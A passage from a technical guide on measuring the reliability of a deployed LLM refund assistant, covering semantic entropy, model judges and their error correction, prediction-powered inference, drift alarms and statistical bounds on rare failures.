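The full method adds up the token probabilities of the answers in each group to get $p_c$. A simpler version uses the share of answers in the group, so it works with hosted models that don't provide probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

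Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return an item, and the assistant answers ten times. Six answers say 30 days from delivery, three say 30 days from the order date, and one says 14 days. (These answers are invented.) The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln0.6+0.3\ln0.3+0.1\ln0.1)\approx0.90$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers gave the same deadline and 2.30 if all ten gave different ones. Comparing the exact texts could produce 2.30 even when every answer gave the same deadline, because each answer might phrase it differently.

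Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of tasks and models, using open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They measured AUROC, the same AUC used in the tests for model changes, which here is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without accounting for meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

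The grouping step can go wrong. In one example, the software put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and raised a false alarm.

These tests also differ from the refund shop in the information the model receives. The researchers withheld the passages that contained the answers, because models that had them made too few errors to study. The shop puts its policy and the order record in every prompt, so its assistant should seldom have to guess a missing fact. Its errors are more likely to come from misreading the policy, and this experiment offers little evidence about such errors.

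#### Is disagreement better than a simple rule?

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) used a version of semantic entropy to decide when a small model should pass a question to a larger one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this measure detected the small model's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.871. It also scored well on made-up arithmetic problems, but a rule based only on the number of digits and operations in the question did almost exactly as well without running a model.

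The shop should make the same comparison. If most of its assistant's mistakes are about returns close to the 30-day limit, a rule that sends every request made between day 28 and day 32 to a clerk might catch as many errors as ten repeated replies would.

Repeated replies also cost money. Pishehvar and colleagues calculate that if a small model answers every question $k$ times and passes a share $r$ of the questions to a large model, this is cheaper than using the large model for everything only when one large-model answer costs more than $k/(1-r)$ small-model answers. With ten replies and 10% of questions passed on, a large-model answer must cost over 11 times as much as a small-model one. A shop could reduce this cost by repeating only a sample of its requests, but it would learn nothing about the rest.

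### Estimating quality from a single reply

In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) avoid repeating the request by using the token probabilities from the ordinary reply. Their system calculates an entropy at each token from the 20 most likely candidates. In the headphones request at temperature 1, the choice between Approve, Deny and Escalate has an entropy of 0.89. A token with only two candidates, at 99% and 1%, would have an entropy of 0.06.

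A reply of 55 tokens gives 55 such values. The system summarises them in up to 17 statistics, including the average, the maximum and the total. A small classifier, trained on replies that someone has marked right or wrong, turns those statistics into a probability that the reply is correct. The system then averages the probabilities over a group of replies, such as all replies to requests about damaged goods, to estimate the group's accuracy.

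The study tested nine open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten sets of mathematics and science questions. After training on one very easy and one very hard set, the system estimated accuracy on the other eight. Its average error ranged from 3 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. For eight of the nine models, the estimates correlated with the true accuracies at 0.90 or higher.

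The choice of training data mattered far more than the type of classifier or statistics. The typical error was 20 to 27 points, depending on the model, when the classifier was trained on one set of questions, and 6 to 16 points when it was trained on four. Training sets that were mostly easy or mostly hard gave poor results, apparently because they contained too few failures or too few successes. The refund shop's 200 old requests might have this weakness, since they would contain only 20 failures if the assistant got 90% of them right.

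The system can estimate accuracy well for a group of replies even when it is almost no help in judging a particular one, because errors in the individual predictions partly cancel in the average. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found good group estimates even where the predictions for single replies were close to chance. The shop could use such a system to identify which type of request needs attention, but not to decide which customer's reply a clerk should check. It also could not detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 88% if the estimates were off by several percentage points.

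Results were weaker on open-ended conversations, where no answer key exists and a model judge's scores took its place. The system predicted the average score for each of 11 categories of real user prompts after training on the other ten. The estimates tracked the judge closely for four of the nine models, with correlations from 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.54 and could have been due to chance. The paper has no explanation for this difference. Even the high correlations show only that the system can reproduce the judge's scores, including any mistakes in them.

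Another limit is that the classifier needs token probabilities. According to the paper, most services that host models expose them, but as noted earlier, most of those on OpenRouter did not. A team that has them should retrain the classifier whenever it changes the temperature, the prompt format or the model, since each change can shift the entropies without changing the quality.

### A repeated mistake looks like certainty

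All these methods assume that a model's output varies more, or its probabilities are more evenly spread, when the model is wrong. That assumption fails for some errors. For example, ten identical denials that all wrongly count the 30 days from the order date have a semantic entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help with systematic errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how badly semantic entropy fails to detect errors that a model repeats consistently. For every wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.5, and classed the error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original. They then tested how well semantic entropy separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and from other errors, using science questions (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA). The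 table gives the AUROC.

| Model | SciQ, varying errors | SciQ, repeated errors | TriviaQA, varying errors | TriviaQA, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

A value below 0.5 means that the wrong answers usually looked more certain than the right ones. This can happen because correct answers sometimes vary, while these errors, by definition, did not. The definition also accounts for much of the drop, because the researchers sorted errors by whether the answers agreed and then scored them with a method that measures disagreement.

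The other results don't follow from the definition. A method based on the probability of the answer's tokens also did much worse on repeated errors, scoring 0.46 to 0.63, compared with 0.65 to 0.86 on varying ones. This suggests that a system like Entropy Sentinel would do poorly on repeated errors too. Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. As models grow, repetition may therefore miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

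How often this happens depends on the questions. Most of ChatGPT's errors on unsupported research hypotheses were repeated, as are many errors on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions that models tend to absorb from their training text. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy on that set, using five answers per question. Wrong answers had a higher average entropy than right ones (0.115 versus 0.060), but the two groups overlapped too much for the difference to be useful. In *BEACON* (2026), which combines many signals to detect false answers, semantic entropy was the strongest single signal but scored only 0.595.

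*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 older open models on TruthfulQA and on Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. The models received several equivalent prompts, which differed in the order of the solved examples for TruthfulQA and of the answer options for Med-HALT. They scored poorly on both sets, but most errors on TruthfulQA stayed the same across prompts, while many on Med-HALT changed, as if the models were guessing. Part of this contrast may come from reordering different parts of the prompt for each set.

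One Med-HALT question concerns a pregnant woman tested for Lyme disease. Llama3-8B picked different drugs depending on the order of the options. A version of it trained to follow instructions always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A doctor who asked the first model twice might notice a problem, but the second model's consistent answers would not reveal one.

Ganesh and colleagues compared the average scores of four detection methods on three sets of questions. The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations, and between right and wrong answers in six. The researchers conclude that the methods "detect consistency, not correctness", which is a little too strong. The methods do measure consistency, but on some tasks it goes along with correctness often enough to help.

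Most of this evidence comes from small or older open models, so it is still unknown what share of the errors made by the leading models of 2026 would repeat in this way.

### When agreement is still worth measuring

When decisions on the same request differ, the shop knows that some are wrong even without an answer key. If ten replies include seven approvals and three denials, at least three are wrong. But if all ten decisions are the same, they could all be right or all be wrong.

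The shop can test how well agreement between repeated answers predicts correctness by repeating requests from its own cases that have verified answers. In this invented example, it sends 1,000 such requests ten times each and takes the most common decision for each.

| Ten replies | Requests | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 900 | 855 | 45 |
| Some differ | 100 | 60 | 40 |

A request with mixed replies is eight times as likely to be decided wrongly as one with unanimous replies (40% against 5%). Sending the 100 mixed requests, a tenth of the total, to a clerk would catch 40 of the 85 errors. The other 45 are among the unanimous decisions, so the clerk should also check a random sample of those.

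Tracking the amount of disagreement over time is riskier. Suppose a new system prompt makes the assistant count from the order date every time, which changes 50 unanimous decisions from right to wrong. Accuracy falls by 5 points, but the share of mixed requests stays at 10%.

The replies must also be able to differ, so the test needs a temperature above 0 and, on a deterministic server, a new seed for each reply.

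Rephrasing a question or asking a second model can expose some errors that a model repeats each time it is asked the same question. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes methods that compare answers to rephrased questions, and one, SAC3, that also compares answers from different models. Tan and colleagues found some support for using a second model. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. They also trained a classifier on the internal states of a second model as it processed the first model's answers. Combining it with a similar classifier for the first model improved the detection of repeated errors in all four models they tested.

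The 9.6% is probably too optimistic for refund decisions. A trivia question has many possible wrong answers, so two wrong models will often give different answers, but a refund request has only two wrong decisions. The models would also share the shop's prompt. If the order record gives the wrong delivery date, both can apply the policy correctly, agree every time and deny a refund the shop owes.

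## Grading by another model, and correcting its errors

A second model can grade the assistant's replies instead of answering the refund requests itself. A model used this way is called a model judge. Unlike user ratings, a judge can cover every reply, and it costs far less than the 800 clerk hours a day the shop would otherwise need. But because the judge is also a language model, its verdicts can vary between runs, change with the wording of its prompt, and be wrong.

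### From rubric to verdict

The team first writes a rubric, a list of what a good reply must do. The refund assistant's rubric might require a reply to count the days from the delivery date, give a decision that follows the policy, and promise nothing the policy doesn't allow. The shop's software sends the judge this rubric with the customer's message, the order record and the assistant's reply, and requests a verdict in a fixed form such as pass or fail. Some teams instead show the judge two replies and ask which is better.

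The software then combines the results. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) grades every response three times on a scale from 0 to 100 and averages the scores. Its rubric has five criteria, with guidance for each band of about 20 points. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do scientific research, is stricter and passes a submission only if it meets every relevant rubric item.

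When a submission must meet every rubric item to pass, small grading errors add up quickly. Suppose a submission meets all 20 items of a rubric, and the judge wrongly fails each item 1% of the time, independently. The submission then fails 18% of the time, and two gradings of it reach different verdicts 30% of the time. *Into the Unknown* therefore has GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 grade the same 52 submissions four times each, and measures agreement on single items separately from agreement on the overall verdict.

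A judge model can grade a reply more easily when it has the correct answer for comparison, as in *Flaw or Artifact?*. Live refund requests have no such answer, so the judge has to work out the right decision from the same policy and order record the assistant used, including any errors in them.

### Two gradings of one unchanged reply

Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, independently on each grading. Two gradings of the same reply differ when exactly one of them is wrong:

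$$0.05\times0.95+0.95\times0.05=9.5\%$$

If the shop has this judge grade the same 200 stored replies twice, 19 verdicts will differ on average. The pass rate will typically change by one or two percentage points.

Taking the majority of three gradings would cut the judge's error rate from 5% to 0.7%, but only because these errors are independent. If the judge misgraded the same 5% of replies every time, the error rate would stay at 5% however many gradings were combined.

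Real judges can be much less consistent than the invented one. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. The most consistent of them, the open model Qwen 3, gave the same judgement on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that question. Yagubyan concludes that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun. This is probably too low, because two single verdicts disagree with each other at least as often as one disagrees with the majority. If ties are rare, the figure could be as high as 23.5%.

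The verdicts were less stable on some questions than on others. On over a quarter of the questions, more than 20% of the verdicts went against the majority, while about three in ten questions got the same verdict all 50 times. The pairs were chosen to be close in quality, so a judge should be steadier on replies that are clearly right or wrong. The order of the two answers also varied at random between trials, and GPT-4o-mini tended to pick the answer it received first, so some of the changes in verdict may be due to order rather than repetition.

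Rewording the judge's prompt while keeping its meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of Yagubyan's test cases. Even with a single prompt, a majority needed 11 votes on average to match the 50-vote result 95% of the time.

Average scores over many cases are steadier than verdicts on single cases. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini grade 200 cases per task ten times. The average scores varied by about as much as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking, which was still little enough to distinguish strong models from weak ones.

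### Steady scores that disagree with people

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, repeating each grading at least three times. The panel included Claude Opus 4.6 and models from Amazon, Meta and Qwen. Because people wrote the essays, the results may not carry over exactly to replies from a refund assistant.

Each judge's scores had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores. Correlation measures how similarly two graders rank the essays, but not how harsh they are. On the Portuguese essays, which are scored from 0 to 1,000, the average scores of the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart, so a student could pass or fail depending on which judge the school chose.

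Averaging repeated gradings made the scores steadier but not much more accurate. On three of the four English essay sets, a second trained person matched the first person's scores more closely than the model judges did.

Switching to a new version of the judge can change scores even when the work being graded stays the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and scores shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points. A school could have mistaken the largest shift for a decline in its students' writing. Calibrating the judges on essays with human scores reduced that false decline to 0.1 points, though the judges still disagreed about individual essays. Regrading 20 fixed essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts. The refund shop could do the same by having every new version of its judge grade a fixed set of replies that a clerk has already checked.

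### Working back from the pass rate

Suppose the judge passes 76% of the assistant's replies. To estimate how many are really correct, the team needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of correct replies it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong replies it fails. Call these $s$ and $c$, and let $\theta$ be the true share of correct replies. The judge passes a share $s$ of the correct replies and a share $1-c$ of the wrong ones, so

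$$\text{observed rate}=\theta s+(1-\theta)(1-c)=\theta(s+c-1)+1-c$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{\text{observed rate}+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

If a model judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, an observed rate of 76% corresponds to a true rate of (0.76 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.56/0.70, or 80%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

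The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 0.7 here, so a 10-point improvement in accuracy would raise the pass rate by only 7 points. If J were 0, the judge would pass right and wrong replies equally often, so its pass rate would contain no information about accuracy.

This judge's raw pass rate also understates the accuracy of an assistant that is right more than two-thirds of the time and overstates the accuracy of one that is right less often, so two assistants look closer in accuracy than they are.

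### A change of style that looks like progress

The correction works only while the two error rates stay the same. Suppose a new version of the assistant gives longer, more confident explanations. It makes the same decisions as before, but the judge now fails only 70% of the wrong replies. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Replies | Number | Passed, old style | Passed, new style |
|---|---|---|---|
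| Right | 800 | 720 | 720 |
| Wrong | 200 | 40 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 760 | 780 |

The observed rate rises from 76% to 78% even though quality has not changed. If the team keeps using the old specificity, the corrected rate rises from 80% to 82.9%, so the correction makes the false improvement larger. With the new specificity of 70%, the formula gives 0.48/0.60, which is still 80%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between the models it grades. Mistral Large graded two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Its J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's.

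Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts showed it 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with one set of error rates for both models increased the apparent gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoided this mistake, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one doesn't make the comparison safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the correction with shared error rates still put Gemma behind by 9 points. In the refund shop, a clerk should therefore check replies from both the old and the new assistant before the team uses a judge to compare them.

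### How sure is the corrected rate?

The team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of hand-checked replies. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

$$\frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{\theta^2s(1-s)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2c(1-c)}{m_0}\right]$$

where $p$ is the observed pass rate over $n$ replies, and the clerk has checked another $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ wrong ones. The first term in the brackets comes from the sample that only the judge graded. The other two come from uncertainty about the judge, so grading more replies with the judge doesn't reduce them.

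Suppose the judge grades 5,000 replies and the clerk checks 200 others, of which 160 are right and 40 wrong. If the team doesn't correct for the judge's errors, the interval is 76% ± 1.2 points, which is narrow but excludes the true rate of 80%. The corrected interval is 80% ± 6.6 points. If the team had used only the clerk's 200 labels, the margin would have been ± 5.5 points.

A judge can make an estimate less precise even after a valid correction. Lee and colleagues calculate when a judge improves precision, assuming it grades an unlimited number of replies. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, each must exceed about 89% to give a more precise estimate than hand labels alone when the assistant is right 80% of the time, and about 96% when the assistant is right 95% of the time.

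None of the seven judges examined met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where human votes served as the ground truth, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons. When GPT-4.1-mini judged the Chatbot Arena answers of six older models, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to detect a small improvement.

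### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same hand labels more efficiently. It corrects the judge's average without estimating sensitivity and specificity.

1. Have the judge grade all the replies.
2. Pick a random sample, and have a clerk label it by hand.
3. Subtract the judge's pass rate on the sample from the clerk's.
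4. Add this average difference to the judge's pass rate on all the replies.

Suppose the judge passes 76% of 5,000 replies. In a random sample of 200 other replies from the same traffic, it passes 75% and the clerk finds 79% correct. The judge's rate is 4 points below the clerk's in the sample, so we add 4 points to 76% and get an estimate of 80%.

A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

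$$\text{estimate}=\text{clerk's rate on sample}+\lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on all}-\text{judge's rate on sample})$$

Setting the judge's weight $\lambda$ to 1 gives the simple method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's grades. The best weight in this example is about 0.61, which gives 79% + 0.61 × 1 point = 79.6%. Fiedler explains that the best weight falls towards 0 as a judge gets worse, so a bad judge adds little noise.

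The table compares the methods for a true accuracy of 80% and 200 hand labels.

| Method | Margin of the 95% interval | Equivalent number of hand labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels alone | ± 5.5 points | 200 |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ± 6.6 points | 141 |
| Prediction-powered, simple | ± 4.9 points | 255 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | ± 4.2 points | 340 |

At best, this judge saves the clerk about 140 labels, because the two usually agree and so their differences vary less than the labels themselves. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, the judge would make about twice as many errors as the assistant. The simple method would then have a margin of 4.4 points, wider than the 3.0 points from hand labels alone.

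#### When the sample is biased

The average difference is only useful if the labelled replies represent the traffic. Suppose the clerk samples replies from customer complaints, and half of them are wrong. The judge passes 55% of the sample and the clerk passes 50%, a difference of −5 points. Adding this to 76% gives 71%, which is 9 points too low.

The correction for sensitivity and specificity can still work despite this kind of bias, because it measures the judge's accuracy separately on right and wrong replies. In simulations, Lee and colleagues also found that when the labelled set had a different share of correct answers from the test set, the prediction-powered estimate was biased but the estimate corrected for sensitivity and specificity wasn't.

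| Labelled sample | Correction for sensitivity and specificity | Prediction-powered, simple |
|---|---|---|
| Random and current | 80% | 80% |
| Half the replies wrong | 80% | 71% |
| Random, but from before the change of style | 82.9% | 82% |

The 80% in the second row depends on the judge making errors at the same rates on complaints as on other replies. Complaints may involve harder cases, which would make that figure wrong too. A new random sample solves all three problems. After the change of style, for example, the judge would pass 78% of the sample and the clerk 80%, so the difference would shrink to 2 points and the estimate would stay at 80%.

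Fiedler's biology comparison shows that even this method can be inaccurate when the judge is very poor. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval started at 5.9, so it excluded the correct value.

### Raising an alarm when accuracy falls

The shop also wants to know when the assistant gets worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimate to raise an alarm when this happens. At each step, the system gets a few cases labelled by hand and a larger number labelled by another model. It combines them into a prediction-powered error rate and averages this rate over all the steps so far.

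The system then calculates a lower bound for that running average and an upper bound for the original error rate, since both are uncertain. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower bound stays valid however often someone checks it, so daily checks don't push the chance of a false alarm above its limit.

In their language-model experiment, Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model. Each step had one hand-labelled question and 15 that only the grading model had labelled. From step 200, they gave Qwen2-VL-2B questions that a larger model had failed.

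| Event | Step |
|---|---|
| Harder questions begin | 200 |
| True running error rate passes the limit | 280 |
| Alarm, with prediction-powered monitoring | about 500 |
| Alarm, with hand labels alone | about 530 |

The alarm came 30 steps sooner, but still about 220 steps after the error rate passed the limit. If the refund shop's clerk labelled ten replies a day, one per step, the delay would be 22 days instead of 25. A better labelling model brought the alarm somewhat sooner, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with the weakest model.

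Part of the delay comes from the running average, which includes all the good early results. If errors rise from 10% to 20% at step 200, the running average is only 13.3% at step 300. A running average suits a team that wants to ignore brief disturbances, but it is poor at catching a sudden fault.

The mathematical guarantee limits false alarms, but not how long a real problem can go on before it triggers an alarm. The default settings allow up to a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run, and a stricter limit would make the system slower. The labelled cases have to be a random sample of current traffic here too.

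### Daily measurement at Pinterest

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system estimates the share of views going to content that breaks a given policy.

Each day the system draws a random sample of posts, favoring posts with many views or a high risk score from another model. A language model labels the sampled posts, typically 10,000 to 100,000 a day for each policy. The system then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling, so the estimate still represents all views.

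Before the team launches a measurement, the judge model has to perform well enough on a check set labelled by policy experts. After launch, people review a random part of the daily sample so the team can estimate the judge's error rates on current content. The team also retests the judge on updated check sets.

The expert labels revealed errors by people as well as by models. The table shows F1 scores for two policies. F1 combines the share of violations found with the share of flagged posts that are violations. The baseline is one trained reviewer who isn't a policy expert.

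| Labeller | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviews | +3.4 points | +2.7 points |
| Majority of three model labels | −1.8 points | −0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −8.8 points | −4.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.2 points | +2.4 points |

The best single model beat the single reviewer on both policies, but another model did clearly worse, so a team can't assume that any leading model will grade well enough. The single-reviewer baseline was also imperfect, and a judge that only matched one reviewer would repeat some of that reviewer's mistakes.

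False positives matter most when violations are rare. Suppose one view in 1,000 is of a violation, and the judge catches 90% of those views but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. The measured rate is then 0.19%, almost double the true 0.1%. Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected rate. They correct it for the judge's sensitivity and specificity when the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the judge's bias approaches the smallest change the system should detect.

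When the measured rate jumps, the team has the model relabel the same posts and sends the most influential ones to experts before it accepts the rise as real. If the refund shop's pass rate falls, it can easily run a similar check by having the judge regrade last month's stored replies. If those replies score lower than they did the first time, at least part of the fall comes from the judge.

### How often anyone tests a monitor

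Pinterest's system is unusual because it has a published record of live use. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, only nine of the 78 sources on monitoring approaches and tools evaluate monitoring in live production.

Of the 45 sources with no formal evaluation, 42 come from what the review calls grey literature, mainly the websites of monitoring tools. These websites claim production use but don't report a test. One vendor reports more than 10 billion monitored model outputs, which shows that customers use the product, but not how many failures it catches or misses. Some vendors may have tested their tools privately, so the lack of a published evaluation isn't evidence that a tool fails.

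Of the 24 offline or controlled evaluations in the review, 22 used stored datasets and two were user studies. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues are of this kind. They are good evidence that the method can detect a drift the researchers created, but weaker evidence about how soon it would detect an unexpected failure in a working product. Pinterest's account describes real use, but the company keeps the rates of violations secret, so outsiders can't check them.

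The gap is particularly wide for generative AI, where vendor claims dominate and model judges are a common detection method. Naveed and colleagues also list the reliability of proxies as an open problem, because monitoring tools still don't establish how uncertain an estimate is when ground truth is missing.

The shop can run its own test to estimate how many wrong decisions would reach customers before anyone noticed. It can copy a month of replies that a clerk has checked, reverse the decision in a growing share of them, and run the judge, the hand-labelled sample and the alarm on the copy. Real errors may take longer to detect, because a judge can often spot a reversed decision more easily than a plausible misreading of the policy.

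## Judging safety when harm is rare and answers vary

A shop that can detect a rise in wrong refunds may still miss a much worse failure that happens once in 100,000 replies. Suppose the shop is choosing between two versions of its refund assistant. Version X decides 96% of refunds correctly, but once in 100,000 replies it gives a customer another customer's home address. Version Y decides 94% correctly and never reveals an address.

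X has the higher average accuracy, and counting each leak as a wrong answer would lower it by only a thousandth of a percentage point. At 5,000 requests a day, X would leak about 18 addresses a year, but it would make 2,000 fewer wrong refund decisions for every address it leaked. The choice therefore depends on whether one leak is worse than 2,000 wrong refund decisions. Accuracy figures don't measure how bad each error is, so Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall reliability score.

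One good answer is also weak evidence that the next will be good. If the assistant mishandles a particular request 2% of the time, a single test will probably get a good reply. But if 100 customers send that request, the chance that all of them get a good reply (pass^k with k = 100) is 13%.

### How steady are refusals?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested whether a model responds the same way each time it receives the same harmful request. Larsen sent 876 requests from two standard test sets to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance.

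Depending on the model, the label changed at least once in the 20 runs for 18% to 28% of requests. The last two columns below count only changes between the five seeds at one temperature.

| Model | Replies that refused | Requests whose label changed, temperature 0 | Requests whose label changed, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
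| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Qwen 3 refused most often but was the least consistent at temperature 0, while Gemma refused least often and was the most consistent. Averages can also mislead when comparing temperatures. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0% of replies, but labels changed more there than at temperature 0. Larsen suspects that some replies at temperature 1 were too incoherent to count as help.

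Some of the label changes come from the grading. Treating partial answers as refusals cuts the average share of requests with a changed label from 24.9% to 11.4%. At temperature 0, at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes came from grading alone, because all five replies in each of those cases were identical. Agreement also varied by topic, with fewer than 16 of the 20 labels matching for 89% of requests about copyrighted material and at least 16 matching for all 15 requests about self-harm. Much of the instability may therefore come from requests where it's unclear whether complying would do harm.

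Larsen kept the wording of each request fixed, so these figures don't measure the effect of harmless rewording. Rewording changes many individual answers on ordinary tasks, and it could also change refusals. The results may not apply to larger hosted models.

Larsen recommends at least three samples per request. For Llama, a single reply matched the majority of all 20 replies 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three matched it 95% of the time. Majority voting is a sensible way to find a model's usual behaviour, but it is the wrong measure when the harm is severe. If a model refuses a request in 19 runs out of 20, the majority vote is a refusal, but one user in 20 still gets the harmful answer. A team worried about severe harm should count every failure.

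### What a thousand clean runs can rule out

Suppose the team tests a model 1,000 times and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 runs, the bound is about 0.3%. On a service that handles ten million requests a day, that allows up to 30,000 failures a day.

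| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 30 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million clean runs, as many as the requests the service receives in three days. The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. But a model that failed 0.01% of the time would also pass a 1,000-run test about 90% of the time, and it would cause 1,000 failures a day.

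Related runs provide less evidence than independent ones, so the bound could be as high as 3% if the 1,000 runs are 100 requests sent ten times each. If the runs are independent but the grader detects only half the failures, the bound doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

The bound holds only if the test requests resemble real traffic. Suppose 1% of live requests are of a kind the test doesn't include, such as messages in a language the team didn't consider. The test provides no information about them, so all of them could fail. The bound becomes 0.99 × 0.3% + 1%, or about 1.3%, which allows 130,000 failures a day. More clean runs of the same test can't bring it below 1%.

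In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) estimate how many replies a model can generate to a given prompt before the first unsafe one. If one in a million replies to a prompt is unsafe, it takes a million replies on average to see one, which is more than most teams can practically sample. They therefore use survival analysis, a set of methods for studies that end before the event of interest has happened to every subject.

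### Forecasting failures that the test didn't produce

A test with no failures can still provide information about how likely failures are. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a 1% chance will usually pass a single test, but researchers can estimate that chance by sampling many replies or, when the behaviour is one particular output, from the model's token probabilities.

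The riskiest prompt in a large sample is usually riskier than the riskiest one in a small sample. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large $n$ it often follows a power law:

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-b}$$

The constants $C$ and $b$ come from fitting a line, on suitable scales, to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

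Under this law, each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor. This invented example uses a factor of 0.75 and two measured values instead of the ten.

| One prompt in | $-\ln Q$ | Elicitation probability | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% | Test |
| 1,000 | 6 | 0.25% | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 1.1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 3.4% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 8.0% | Forecast |

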